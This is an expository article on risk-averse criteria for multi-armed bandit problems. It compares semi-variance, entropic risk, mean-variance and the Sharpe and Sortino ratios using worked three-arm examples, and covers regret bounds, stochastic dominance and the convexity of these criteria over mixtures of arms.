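# Risk-averse objectives in multi-armed bandits: semi-variance, entropic risk, mean-variance, and the Sharpe and Sortino ratios

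## Bandit problems and how to score a stream of rewards

A multi-armed bandit problem is a decision problem from statistics and machine learning in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options. Each choice pays a random reward, and the learner does not know beforehand which option pays best or how reliably each one pays. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms. An ordinary slot machine has one arm and is called a bandit because it takes people's money. They considered clinical trials a more worthwhile setting, with several treatments of unknown effect and a long line of patients. Tan, L.A. and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, date the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

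The goal in most work on bandits is a high average reward. Risk-averse versions also penalise bad or erratic outcomes, using criteria such as semi-variance, entropic risk, mean-variance and the Sharpe and Sortino ratios. Researchers mostly studied these criteria one at a time until *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) set out a common theory. Changing the goal can change which policy is best even when every reward distribution is known, so it can also change the benchmark used to judge a learner who doesn't know the distributions.

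### Arms, pulls and policies

A bandit problem has $K$ options, called arms. Arm $i$ has a fixed reward distribution $F_i$, unknown to the learner. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner pulls one arm and receives an independent draw from its distribution. A policy is a rule for choosing the next arm, possibly at random, based on past pulls and rewards. The pull count $\tau_i(T)$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $i$ by round $T$. This count is random even if the policy is deterministic, because the choices depend on the rewards.

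The learner sees only the reward of the arm it has just pulled, so every pull both earns a reward and provides information about that arm. These two purposes conflict. Suppose two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1, and after ten pulls of each, their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. Chance alone moves the difference between two such averages by about 0.2, so the lead is very weak evidence that the first arm is better. If the learner pulls only the leading arm from now on (exploitation), it may stay with the worse arm for good, but continuing to test both (exploration) gives up expected reward on each pull of the worse arm.

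Herbert Robbins gave an early answer for two arms in 1952. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes his rule. The learner pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far, except in a sparse set of rounds chosen in advance, when it pulls the arm it has tried less often. These rounds never stop, so both averages converge to the true means, but these rounds become so rare that their effect on the average reward vanishes. In the long run, the average reward matches that of the better arm.

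### Regret, and why it grows like log T

Robbins's result leaves open how fast the learner gets there. The usual measure is regret: the expected total reward from pulling the best arm every time, minus the expected total the learner collects. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of arm $i$, $\mu^*$ for the largest mean and $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap. Each pull of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ in expectation, so

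$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[\tau_i(T)],$$

where $X_t$ is the reward in round $t$. Low regret therefore means few pulls of inferior arms.

A simple policy explores at random with a fixed probability, say one round in ten, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. With two arms, half of the random pulls land on the worse one, or 5% of all rounds, no matter how many rounds are played. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$. They show that shrinking the exploration probability like $1/t$ reduces the growth to $\log T$, provided the learner tunes the rate to the size of the gaps between the arms' mean rewards.

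No policy that does well on every problem can improve on logarithmic growth in regret. Lai and Robbins proved that if a policy's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every problem, then for large $T$ it must pull each inferior arm at least about $\log T / I$ times. $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's distribution and the best arm's, which measures how quickly samples distinguish the two. For normal rewards with a common variance $\sigma^2$, $I$ equals $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the learner needs at least about $2\sigma^2 \log T/\Delta^2$ pulls, a bound that quadruples when the gap $\Delta$ is halved.

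To see why, let arm 2 be the worse of two arms, and imagine a second world that differs only in that arm 2 is slightly better than arm 1. A good policy must pull arm 2 nearly all the time in that second world. If arm 2 yields $m$ rewards in the real world, the same rewards could also occur in the imagined one, with a likelihood roughly $e^{-mI}$ times as large. If the policy stops pulling arm 2 when $m$ is well short of $\log T/I$, that factor is well above $1/T$. So with probability well above $1/T$, the policy receives the same rewards in the imagined world, stops pulling arm 2 there too, and loses a little on almost all of the $T$ rounds. Its expected loss in that world then grows like a power of $T$, contrary to the assumption.

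An upper confidence bound (UCB) policy comes close to this limit by treating each arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Lai and Robbins devised the first such rules; the version called UCB1, from Auer and colleagues, is much easier to compute. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives an arm with $s$ pulls by round $t$ the index

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}}$$

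and the learner pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm can top the list because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it. In the latter case the pull adds data and the bonus shrinks. After $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls of an inferior arm its bonus is at most half the gap, and from then on only a misleading run of rewards, from that arm or from the best one, can bring it back to the top. Auer and colleagues bound the expected number of pulls of such an arm by $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ plus a constant below 5. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds that is about 11,000 pulls, or 1.1% of the total. The factor 8 is generous, and their more elaborate UCB2 brings it down almost to one half.

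The size of the bonus depends on how fast the average reward converges to its mean, which depends on the tails of the reward distribution. Many results assume sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. This includes all bounded rewards. Tan and colleagues call a centred reward $X$ sub-Gaussian if $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{rX}] \le r^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $r$. The average of $n$ independent rewards then exceeds its mean by $x$ or more with probability at most $e^{-nx^2/(2\sigma^2)}$.

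Logarithmic regret also assumes that the arms differ by a fixed amount. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small for a given $T$, the guarantee weakens to order $\sqrt{T}$. *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, the journal version of Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi's theory, divides regret by the number of rounds, which turns these two rates into $\log T/T$ and $1/\sqrt{T}$. This suits risk criteria because a ratio or a variance describes the whole record of rewards and is not a sum of values from each round.

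### A drug trial in which the average misleads

Suppose a trial compares two drugs on a health score. Drug A improves 98 patients in 100 by 10 points and kills the other 2, and the trial scores each death as −100. Drug B improves every patient by 7 points. Drug A has the higher average, 7.8 against 7, so a policy with low regret will give it to nearly everyone, and 2% of those patients will die. Cassel and colleagues use a trial of this kind to motivate their work, and suggest that someone who wants to control the fatality rate might look at the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, drug A averages −34 and drug B averages 7.

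One response is to keep the average but count a death as a larger loss. If a death counts as −1,000 instead of −100, drug A's average falls to −10.2 and the ranking reverses. This works well enough for a dislike of particular outcomes, but not for a dislike of spread, because how far a reward lies from the average depends on all the other rewards. Assigning a fixed value to each outcome can't capture that. Tan and colleagues give the example of a traveller with an important meeting, who may accept a slightly longer expected journey in return for a predictable one.

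### From a list of rewards to a distribution

To score a whole record, start with its empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each reward received so far. After the rewards 3, −1, 3 and 0 it puts weight one half on 3 and one quarter each on −1 and 0. As a formula,

$$\hat F_T(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{X_t \le y\},$$

the share of rewards no greater than $y$. A criterion $U$ is a function that gives any reward distribution a number, with higher numbers better. The learner tries to make the expected value of $U(\hat F_T)$ as large as possible. When $U$ is the mean, this is the ordinary bandit problem.

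For a fixed number of rewards $T$, every score that ignores their order is a function of the empirical distribution $\hat F_T$. Cassel and colleagues include a proof. Reordering the rewards doesn't change $\hat F_T$, so a function of $\hat F_T$ cannot depend on order. Conversely, $\hat F_T$ and $T$ determine the sorted list of rewards, since a value that occurs $k$ times appears as a jump of height $k/T$. Two records with the same length and the same empirical distribution are therefore reorderings of each other. A score that ignores order gives them the same value, so it depends only on $\hat F_T$ when $T$ is fixed.

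The lemma allows a different function for each length of record. Using one $U$ for all lengths is a further assumption, which Cassel and colleagues justify by saying that the learner's preferences should not change with time. This assumption excludes some scores, such as the total reward. The records (1, 2) and (1, 1, 2, 2) have the same empirical distribution but totals of 3 and 6, so no single $U$ can give both totals. A single $U$ can give the average reward, which depends only on the empirical distribution.

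No criterion $U$ depends on the order in which rewards arrive. The sequences +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, −1, +1, −1 have the same empirical distribution, so they get the same score under $U$, even though an investor's running total falls by 2 from its peak in the first and by 1 in the second. The order hardly matters for patients in a trial, but it matters a great deal for a gambler who must stop when the money runs out.

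### Mixing arms in time is not holding a portfolio

A learner who uses several arms produces a record with rewards from all of them. Sorting that record by arm gives

$$\hat F_T = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\tau_i(T)}{T}\,\hat F_{i},$$

where $\hat F_{i}$ is the empirical distribution of the rewards from arm $i$ alone. If the learner's pull fractions settle at $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the record approaches the mixture

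$$F_p = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i F_i.$$

In the long run, alternating between two arms gives the same mixture of rewards as choosing between them by a fair coin toss before every pull, with weight one half on each arm.

Alternating between arms differs from diversification, where an investor spreads money over several assets at once. Diversification can remove all the variance in cases where alternating removes none. Suppose that in each period a fair coin decides which of two assets pays +1 and which pays −1. An investor who holds half of each gets 0 every time, with variance 0. An investor who puts everything into one asset this period and everything into the other the next still gets +1 or −1 each time, with variance 1. The portfolio averages the two outcomes within a period, so one asset's loss cancels the other's gain. Alternating averages only the distributions, so the mixture $F_p$ depends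 only on the separate distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$, not on how the two assets move together.

Alternating between arms can even create variance when neither arm has any. If one arm always pays 0 and another always pays 2, each has variance 0, but playing them equally often gives rewards with variance 1. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, describe the general pattern that combining two random losses reduces variability, whereas choosing at random between two distributions increases it.

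Someone who prefers more spread in their rewards can do better by alternating between arms than by always pulling the same one. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) scores a policy by the mixture of arms it pulls, and gives an example where the goal is to maximise the Gini deviation, a measure of dispersion. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$; otherwise the reward is 0. For rewards of this kind, the Gini deviation is the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 0. With $p = 0.9$, each arm alone scores 0.09, and an equal mixture scores 0.25.

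Decision theory makes a similar distinction. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains that classical expected utility theory concerns choices among lotteries, which are probability distributions, while mathematical finance works with random variables, which also record which outcomes occur together. The paper cites a 1989 result by Dekel that a risk-averse person who likes mixtures of lotteries will also like diversified holdings. The variance example shows that the converse is false, since a person who wants low variance likes the portfolio but has no reason to like alternating between the assets. A bandit learner who pulls one arm per round can only alternate. The learner can hold half of each asset only if that portfolio is offered as a separate arm, which in the example pays 0 every time.

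## Six criteria and how they rank the same arms

Six common choices for the criterion $U$, drawn from finance and utility theory, are below-target semi-variance, entropic risk, variance, mean-variance, the Sharpe ratio and the Sortino ratio. Cassel and colleagues negate variance and semi-variance so that a higher score is better for all six. The best arm often depends on the criterion, and three arms are enough to show this.

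- Arm A pays 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability.
- Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1.
- Arm C pays 2 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

Arms A, B and C have means 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6, so C is best in the ordinary bandit problem. C's reward has the same distribution as 3 minus B's, so both arms have variance 1.44, but B's rare outcome is a large gain and C's is a loss. A's variance is only 0.01. The calculations below use a target $r$ of 0.5, a small constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and risk-aversion parameters $\rho$ and $\theta$ of 1 unless stated otherwise.

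### Semi-variance: counting only the shortfalls

The negative below-target semi-variance is

$$U(F) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r - X,\,0)^2\right].$$

Rewards above the target add nothing, and a shortfall twice as large counts four times as much. A and B never give a reward below 0.5, so both score 0. C falls 2.5 below the target one time in ten and scores −0.625. If the rewards are in dollars, this score is in squared dollars.

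Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, credit Harry Markowitz with suggesting semi-variance in 1959 as a replacement for variance, and Peter Fishburn with extending the fixed-target version in 1977 to a class of measures that allows powers other than the square. For arm C, the power 0 gives the probability of a shortfall, 0.1, and the power 1 gives the average shortfall, 0.25.

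Semi-variance alone gives the same score to A, B and an arm that always returns exactly 0.5. It has to be combined with a measure that rewards high outcomes, usually the mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński argue that in this case the shortfall should be measured from the arm's own mean, so that every below-average outcome counts. The semi-variance is then 0.144 for B and 1.296 for C. Because the arms are mirror images, these add up to 1.44, the variance of each arm. The bandit criterion instead uses the same fixed target for every arm, so the learner can score each reward separately and average the results.

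### Entropic risk: the sure payment worth as much as the arm

Entropic risk is

$$U(F) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta X}\right], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

A higher entropic risk is better in this convention, despite the name. The formula comes from expected utility theory, in which a person ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Here the utility of a reward $x$ is $-e^{-\theta x}$, which rises with $x$ but ever more slowly. Setting the utility of a sure payment $c$ equal to the expected utility of the arm gives $-e^{-\theta c} = -\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$, and solving for $c$ gives the formula above. Entropic risk is therefore the sure payment that this person finds as good as the arm, so it has the same unit as the rewards. Ang, Lim and Chang (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Entropic Risk Bandits*, cite a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson for the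 measure.

With $\theta = 1$, the sure payments are 0.895 for A, 1.103 for B and 0.150 for C. C's is so low because the exponential magnifies losses. Its reward of −2 has a probability of only 10% but accounts for 86% of the expectation $\mathbb{E}[e^{-X}]$. B's windfall accounts for about 0.2% of the corresponding expectation, so B is worth only slightly more than the reward of 1 it nearly always gives.

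Entropic risk approaches the mean as $\theta$ shrinks to zero, and the arm's lowest possible reward as $\theta$ grows. That lowest reward is 0.8 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C. C is therefore best for a person with little risk aversion, but B overtakes it at a $\theta$ of about 0.36.

### Variance and mean-variance

Negative variance is $-\sigma^2 = -\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^2]$, where $\mu$ is the arm's mean. It pays no attention to how large the rewards are: an arm that always pays −100 gets the best possible score, 0. Mean-variance puts the mean back in,

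$$U(F) = \mu - \rho\sigma^2, \qquad \rho \ge 0,$$

so $\rho$ is the amount of average reward that the learner would give up to remove one unit of variance. The scores are 0.89 for A, −0.04 for B and 0.16 for C.

The weight $\rho$ has units of one over reward, so changing the unit of reward without rescaling $\rho$ can change the ranking. Suppose the rewards above are in dollars and we convert them to tens of dollars. The means shrink by a factor of 10 and the variances by a factor of 100. With $\rho$ still at 1, the scores become 0.090, 0.126 and 0.146, and C is now best. To keep the ranking, $\rho$ has to rise to 10. The parameter $\theta$ in entropic risk needs the same adjustment.

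Trading mean against variance goes back to Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). He called a portfolio efficient if it has the highest mean for its variance and the lowest variance for its mean. He left the choice among efficient portfolios to the investor instead of combining mean and variance into one score. Of the three arms, A and C are efficient. B isn't, since C has the same variance and a higher mean, so no value of $\rho$ can put B first. C has the highest mean-variance for $\rho$ below about 0.49, and A has the highest above that.

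Markowitz rejected maximising expected return mainly because it never makes a diversified portfolio better than all the undiversified ones, and he considered diversification both common and sensible. Penalising variance solved the problem because diversification can reduce variance. A bandit learner can only alternate between arms, so penalising variance in bandits needs a different justification.

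### The Sharpe and Sortino ratios

The Sharpe ratio divides the average reward above the target by the standard deviation, and the Sortino ratio replaces the variance with the below-target semi-variance:

$$\text{Sharpe} = \frac{\mu - r}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{Sortino} = \frac{\mu - r}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}[\max(r-X,0)^2]}}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. The original financial versions don't have it.

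William Sharpe proposed his ratio in papers published in 1966 and 1975 (Gundersen, 2022, *The Sharpe Ratio*). It replaces $r$ with the return on a nearly risk-free investment, such as a high-quality bond. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* describes it as the industry standard for risk-adjusted return, but Sharpe first meant it as a forecast for a single period and called it the reward-to-variability ratio. The Sortino ratio is named after Frank Sortino, a finance professor who argued for measuring risk by returns below a target.

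Both ratios are unitless, so converting rewards from dollars to cents doesn't change them, provided $r$ and $\varepsilon$ are converted too. The Sharpe ratio does depend on the length of the period. Over $n$ independent periods, the average excess reward grows by a factor of $n$ and the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so without $\varepsilon$ the ratio grows by $\sqrt{n}$. A monthly ratio of 0.3 becomes a yearly ratio of about 1.04. Two published Sharpe ratios are therefore directly comparable only if they cover the same length of time.

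Neither ratio has a parameter for risk aversion, but the target $r$ partly serves as one. With $r = 0.5$, arm A has by far the highest Sharpe ratio. Raising $r$ to 0.85 leaves A with almost no excess reward, and C becomes best.

Cassel and colleagues apply the ratios only when the mean is at least the target $r$. Below the target the numerator is negative, so extra risk enlarges the denominator and raises the ratio toward zero. For example, an arm that always pays 1 less than the target has a Sortino ratio of about −1. An arm that falls short by 1 nine times in ten and by 11 otherwise never pays more than the first, yet its ratio is higher, at about −0.55.

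### The rankings side by side

| Criterion | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | C |
| Negative semi-variance | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | A and B |
| Entropic risk | 0.895 | 1.103 | 0.150 | B |
| Negative variance | −0.01 | −1.44 | −1.44 | A |
| Mean-variance | 0.89 | −0.04 | 0.16 | A |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 | A |
| Sortino ratio | 4 | 9 | 1.38 | B |

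Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since risk-averse people can reasonably differ over whether to choose B or C. C yields twice as much as B on most pulls and has the higher mean, but one pull in ten loses 2. Nobody who wants more reward has a reason to choose A over B, because A never yields more than 1 and B never yields less than 1. Mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio nevertheless rank A first and B last.

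B's windfall lowers both its mean-variance and its Sharpe ratio. If B always paid 1, its mean-variance would be 1 and its Sharpe ratio 5, both better than A's. Raising the payment to 5 on a tenth of the pulls adds 0.4 to the mean but 1.44 to the variance, so mean-variance falls to −0.04 and the Sharpe ratio to 0.75. A criterion is monotone if improving some rewards and worsening none can never lower the score, so neither of these criteria is monotone.

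For mean-variance it is easy to see when this can happen. Suppose an arm pays $x$ with probability $p$, and $x$ rises by a tiny amount $h$. The mean rises by $ph$ and the variance changes by $2p(x-\mu)h$, so the score changes by

$$ph\,\bigl[1 - 2\rho(x - \mu)\bigr].$$

This is negative only if $x$ is more than $1/(2\rho)$ above the mean. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reward can be more than 1 above the mean, so mean-variance is monotone for every $\rho$ up to one half. Mean-variance can therefore fail to be monotone only if the weight on variance is large or some rewards are far above the mean. B's windfall is 3.6 above its mean, far past the limit of 0.5 for $\rho = 1$.

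### Stochastic dominance

Decision theory uses first-degree stochastic dominance to separate mistakes from differences in taste. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński say that one distribution dominates another in this sense if, for every $y$, its probability of a reward of $y$ or less is no higher than the other's, and for some $y$ it is lower. Everyone who prefers more to less, whether cautious or fond of gambling, should then prefer the dominant distribution. B dominates A in this sense.

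Second-degree dominance compares average shortfalls. For each level $y$, let

$$S(y) = \mathbb{E}[\max(y - X,\,0)] = \int_{-\infty}^{y} F(z)\,dz.$$

A distribution dominates another in the second degree if its $S(y)$ is never higher and is somewhere lower. Every risk-averse person who prefers more to less should then prefer it. Second-degree dominance doesn't rank B and C. B can't dominate C because dominance requires a mean at least as high, and B's is lower. C can't dominate B because its average shortfall below 0 is 0.2 and B's is zero.

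Entropic risk respects both kinds of dominance because its utility function always rises and always flattens. Semi-variance respects them too, though it can produce ties, as it does for A and B. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński credit this result to a 1974 paper by Porter, and a formula they prove makes the reason plain:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r - X,0)^2] = 2\int_{-\infty}^{r} S(y)\,dy.$$

If one arm's average shortfall is no higher than another's at every level, its integral is no higher either. The Sortino ratio also has this property when the mean is at least $r$, because the dominant arm's numerator is at least as large and its denominator is no larger.

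Ogryczak and Ruszczyński also repair the mean-risk approach without using a fixed target. They subtract from the mean a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard semideviation, the square root of the semi-variance below the arm's own mean, and prove that this criterion respects second-degree dominance if $\lambda$ is at most 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the three arms score 0.83, 1.02 and 0.46, so B is best. With $\lambda = 2$, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.64, so the criterion again wrongly ranks A above B.

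*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* proposes a related repair, partly because people's recorded choices seldom show the violations that mean-variance implies. It subtracts a multiple of the mean absolute semideviation, the average amount by which utility falls below its mean. The average deviation below the mean always equals the average deviation above it, so if utility is simply the reward, B and C both get 0.36. In that case the measure doesn't distinguish a rare windfall from a rare loss, even though it counts only deviations below the mean.

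### For and against variance

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, used mean-variance as their criterion and listed the objections to it. It isn't monotone. It treats deviations above and below the mean alike, although an investor usually fears only losses. Expected utility theory supports it, they write, only when rewards are normally distributed. The last objection is slightly too strong, since a quadratic utility $x - bx^2$ also has an expected value that depends only on the mean and the variance. But when $b$ is positive, this utility eventually falls as rewards rise, so monotonicity still fails.

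Their remaining objection is that mean-variance isn't a coherent measure of risk. Tan and colleagues list four requirements for coherence: monotonicity, subadditivity, homogeneity and translation invariance. Subadditivity means that combining two holdings can't produce more risk than they have separately. Homogeneity means that doubling every outcome doubles the risk. This objection matters less for a bandit learner. Entropic risk isn't coherent either, because it isn't homogeneous, but it never ranks A above B. Subadditivity concerns assets held together, and the learner can't hold arms together. Monotonicity is the most important of the four requirements for choosing an arm.

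Markowitz acknowledged that an investor who cares only about mean and variance never accepts a fair bet, because the bet adds variance and leaves the mean unchanged. An investor who also cares about the third moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, will accept some fair bets. The third moment distinguishes B (4.608), which resembles a lottery ticket, from C (−4.608), which resembles the business of insuring houses. Markowitz linked a liking for a high third moment with gambling and recommended his rule for institutions that want to avoid gambling. That is a reasonable argument for turning down lottery tickets, but not for choosing A over B, because B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more.

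A stronger defence is that variance may be good enough in practice. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, asks whether mean and variance closely approximate the investor's expected utility. If they do, the investor can choose well without working out an exact utility function. Variance also ranks arms the same way over any number of rounds because, as Sani and colleagues point out, the variance of the sum of $n$ independent rewards from one arm is $n$ times the variance of a single reward. Entropic risk shares this property, because the expectation of a product of independent exponentials is the product of their expectations. Some other risk measures lack it, including value-at-risk, a low percentile of the rewards.

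### When mean-variance and entropic risk agree

For normally distributed rewards the approximation is exact. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{-\theta x}$ gives the exponent

$$-\theta x - \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{(x - \mu + \theta\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \theta\mu + \frac{\theta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The squared term on the right belongs to another normal density, with the same variance and its centre moved to $\mu - \theta\sigma^2$, so it integrates to 1 with the usual constant. What remains is $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}] = e^{-\theta\mu + \theta^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $-\theta$ gives

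$$U(F) = \mu - \frac{\theta}{2}\sigma^2,$$

which is mean-variance with $\rho = \theta/2$. Ang and colleagues use this identity to treat entropic risk in bandits with normal rewards. Monotonicity causes no trouble there. Two normal distributions with different variances always cross, so one can dominate the other in the first degree only if the variances are equal and its mean is higher. Mean-variance then ranks them correctly for every $\rho$.

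For other distributions with finite exponential moments, expanding the logarithm for small $\theta$ gives

$$U(F) = \mu - \frac{\theta}{2}\sigma^2 + \frac{\theta^2}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^3] - \cdots$$

The third term raises B's score and lowers C's. At $\theta = 0.1$ it is small, so mean-variance with $\rho = 0.05$ gives B and C scores of 1.328 and 1.528, close to the exact entropic values of 1.335 and 1.520. At $\theta = 1$ the approximation ranks the two arms in the wrong order, giving 0.68 for B and 0.88 for C when the exact values are 1.103 and 0.150.

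The table above compares $\rho = 1$ with $\theta = 1$, but the equivalent degree of risk aversion is $\theta = 2$. With $\theta = 2$, the entropic values become 0.890, 1.053 and −0.850, so B is still best and the criteria still disagree. They disagree here because of the shape of the reward distributions, and a small $\theta$ reduces the disagreement only by making that shape matter less.

### Reading other papers: signs and parameters

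Researchers write these criteria with different signs, and the same Greek letter can mean opposite things. Cassel and colleagues maximise $\mu - \rho\sigma^2$, where a larger $\rho$ means more aversion to risk. Sani and colleagues minimise $\sigma^2 - \rho\mu$, where a larger $\rho$ means more tolerance of it. At $\rho = 0$, the first formula depends only on the mean and the second only on the variance. At $\rho = 4$, the first ranks arm A highest and the second ranks arm C highest. Tan and colleagues maximise $\gamma\mu - \sigma^2$, which is Sani and colleagues' formula with the sign reversed and $\gamma$ in place of $\rho$.

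The weight on variance used here is the reciprocal of a positive risk tolerance. Both conventions rank the arms the same way, but they scale regret differently. A loss measured by $\gamma\mu - \sigma^2$ is $\gamma$ times the loss measured by $\mu - \sigma^2/\gamma$, so numerical regret bounds from two papers must be on the same scale before they can be compared. Entropic risk differs only in sign. Ang and colleagues minimise $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\gamma X}]$, where their $\gamma$ equals $\theta$ here.

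## Which criteria are linear, convex or quasiconvex

If a learner divides its pulls among several arms in fixed proportions, the empirical distribution of its rewards approaches the mixture $F_p$. If the criterion is the mean, the mixture's value is the weighted average of the arms' values. Under other criteria, it can be lower than that average, and sometimes lower than the value of every arm in the mixture. The best policy depends on whether a mixture can have a higher value than the best arm.

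### Three shapes over mixtures

A criterion $U$ is linear if, for all arms and all proportions,

$$U(F_p) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\, U(F_i).$$

It is convex if the left side is never larger than the right side, and quasiconvex if a mixture is never worth more than the best arm in it:

$$U(F_p) \le \max_{i:\,p_i>0} U(F_i).$$

Every linear criterion is convex. Every convex criterion is quasiconvex, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it.

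Wang and Wu point out that quasiconvexity depends only on how a criterion ranks distributions, while convexity also depends on the values it assigns them. If one arm always pays 1 and another always pays 100, an equal mixture has a mean of 50.5, the average of the two arms' means. The base-10 logarithm of the mean ranks all distributions of positive rewards in the same order as the mean does, but it assigns 0 and 2 to the arms and 1.70 to the mixture. Because 1.70 is above the arms' average of 1, the logarithm of the mean is not convex, though it is still quasiconvex.

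### From distributions to one or two numbers

The expected value of any fixed function $g$ of the reward is linear. A draw from the mixture amounts to choosing arm $i$ with probability $p_i$ and then drawing a reward from it, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{F_p}[g(X)] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\, \mathbb{E}_{F_i}[g(X)].$$

Cassel and colleagues use this to simplify the classification. They write each criterion as an ordinary function $h$ of one or two such expectations. Four expectations are enough for all six criteria:

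$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[X], \quad q = \mathbb{E}[X^2], \quad s = \mathbb{E}[\max(r-X,0)^2], \quad w = \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}].$$

Each arm is then a point on a line or in a plane, and a mixture of arms is the weighted average of their points. If $h$ is convex in those coordinates, $U$ is convex over mixtures.

Negative semi-variance is linear because $h(s) = -s$. With target $r = 0.5$, arm B scores 0 and arm C scores −0.625, so an equal mixture of them scores −0.3125. The argument for linearity requires a fixed target, because if each distribution's shortfalls were measured from its own mean, the function inside the expectation would change from one mixture to the next.

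### Entropic risk

For entropic risk, $h(w) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log w$. The logarithm is concave, which means that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Multiplying by $-1/\theta$ reverses the inequality:

$$U(F_p) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \sum_{i} p_i w_i \;\le\; -\frac{1}{\theta}\sum_{i} p_i \log w_i = \sum_i p_i\, U(F_i).$$

Entropic risk is therefore convex. With $\theta = 1$, arms B and C are worth 1.103 and 0.150, an average of 0.627, but an equal mixture of them is worth 0.517. C's rare loss dominates the expectation $w$, and halving its probability reduces its effect on the sure payment by less than half.

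However, a mixture's value always lies between those of its worst and best arms, because its $w$ is an average of the arms' values of $w$ and $h$ is a decreasing function of $w$ alone. Decision theorists call this property betweenness. Wang and Wu credit the term to Dekel (1986) and explain that the property was a way to weaken the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Entropic risk has it because it ranks distributions exactly as the linear criterion $-\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$ does. The logarithm changes the scale, and therefore the size of any loss, but not the ranking.

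### The variance of a mixture

Variance uses two expectations, because $\sigma^2 = q - \mu^2$. An arm with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ has a second moment of $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$. Averaging the second moments and subtracting the square of the mixture's mean, $\mu_p = \sum_i p_i\mu_i$, gives

$$\sigma_p^2 = \sum_i p_i(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2) - \mu_p^2 = \sum_i p_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i p_i(\mu_i - \mu_p)^2.$$

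The first sum is the average of the arms' variances. The second is the variance between their means, which increases the total variance when the learner moves between arms with different mean rewards. With two arms, the second sum equals $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$, which is largest at $p=1/2$.

Arms A and B have means 0.9 and 1.4 and variances 0.01 and 1.44. In an equal mixture, the average of the variances is 0.725. Each mean is 0.25 from the mixture's mean of 1.15, which adds $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, so the mixture's variance is 0.7875. B and C have nearly equal means, so mixing them equally adds only 0.01 to their common variance of 1.44.

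Since the second sum is never negative, the variance of a mixture is at least the average variance, and negative variance is convex. Mean-variance adds the mean, which is linear, so it is convex too:

$$U(F_p) = \sum_i p_i\, U(F_i) - \rho\sum_i p_i(\mu_i-\mu_p)^2.$$

With $\rho = 1$, the equal mixture of A and B scores 0.3625, which is 0.0625 below the average of their scores. The formula gives exactly how much mixing lowers the score. If all the arms have the same mean, this reduction is zero and mean-variance is linear over their mixtures.

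Unlike entropic risk, mean-variance can score a mixture below every arm in it. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and another always pays 4. With $\rho = 1$, the arms score 0 and 4, but an equal mixture has mean 2 and variance 4, so it scores −2. Entropic risk with $\theta = 1$ values the same mixture at 0.675, between the two arms. Mean-variance therefore ranks a certain 0 above an equal chance of 0 or 4. This violates monotonicity again, because the mixture never pays less than 0.

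### The Sharpe and Sortino ratios

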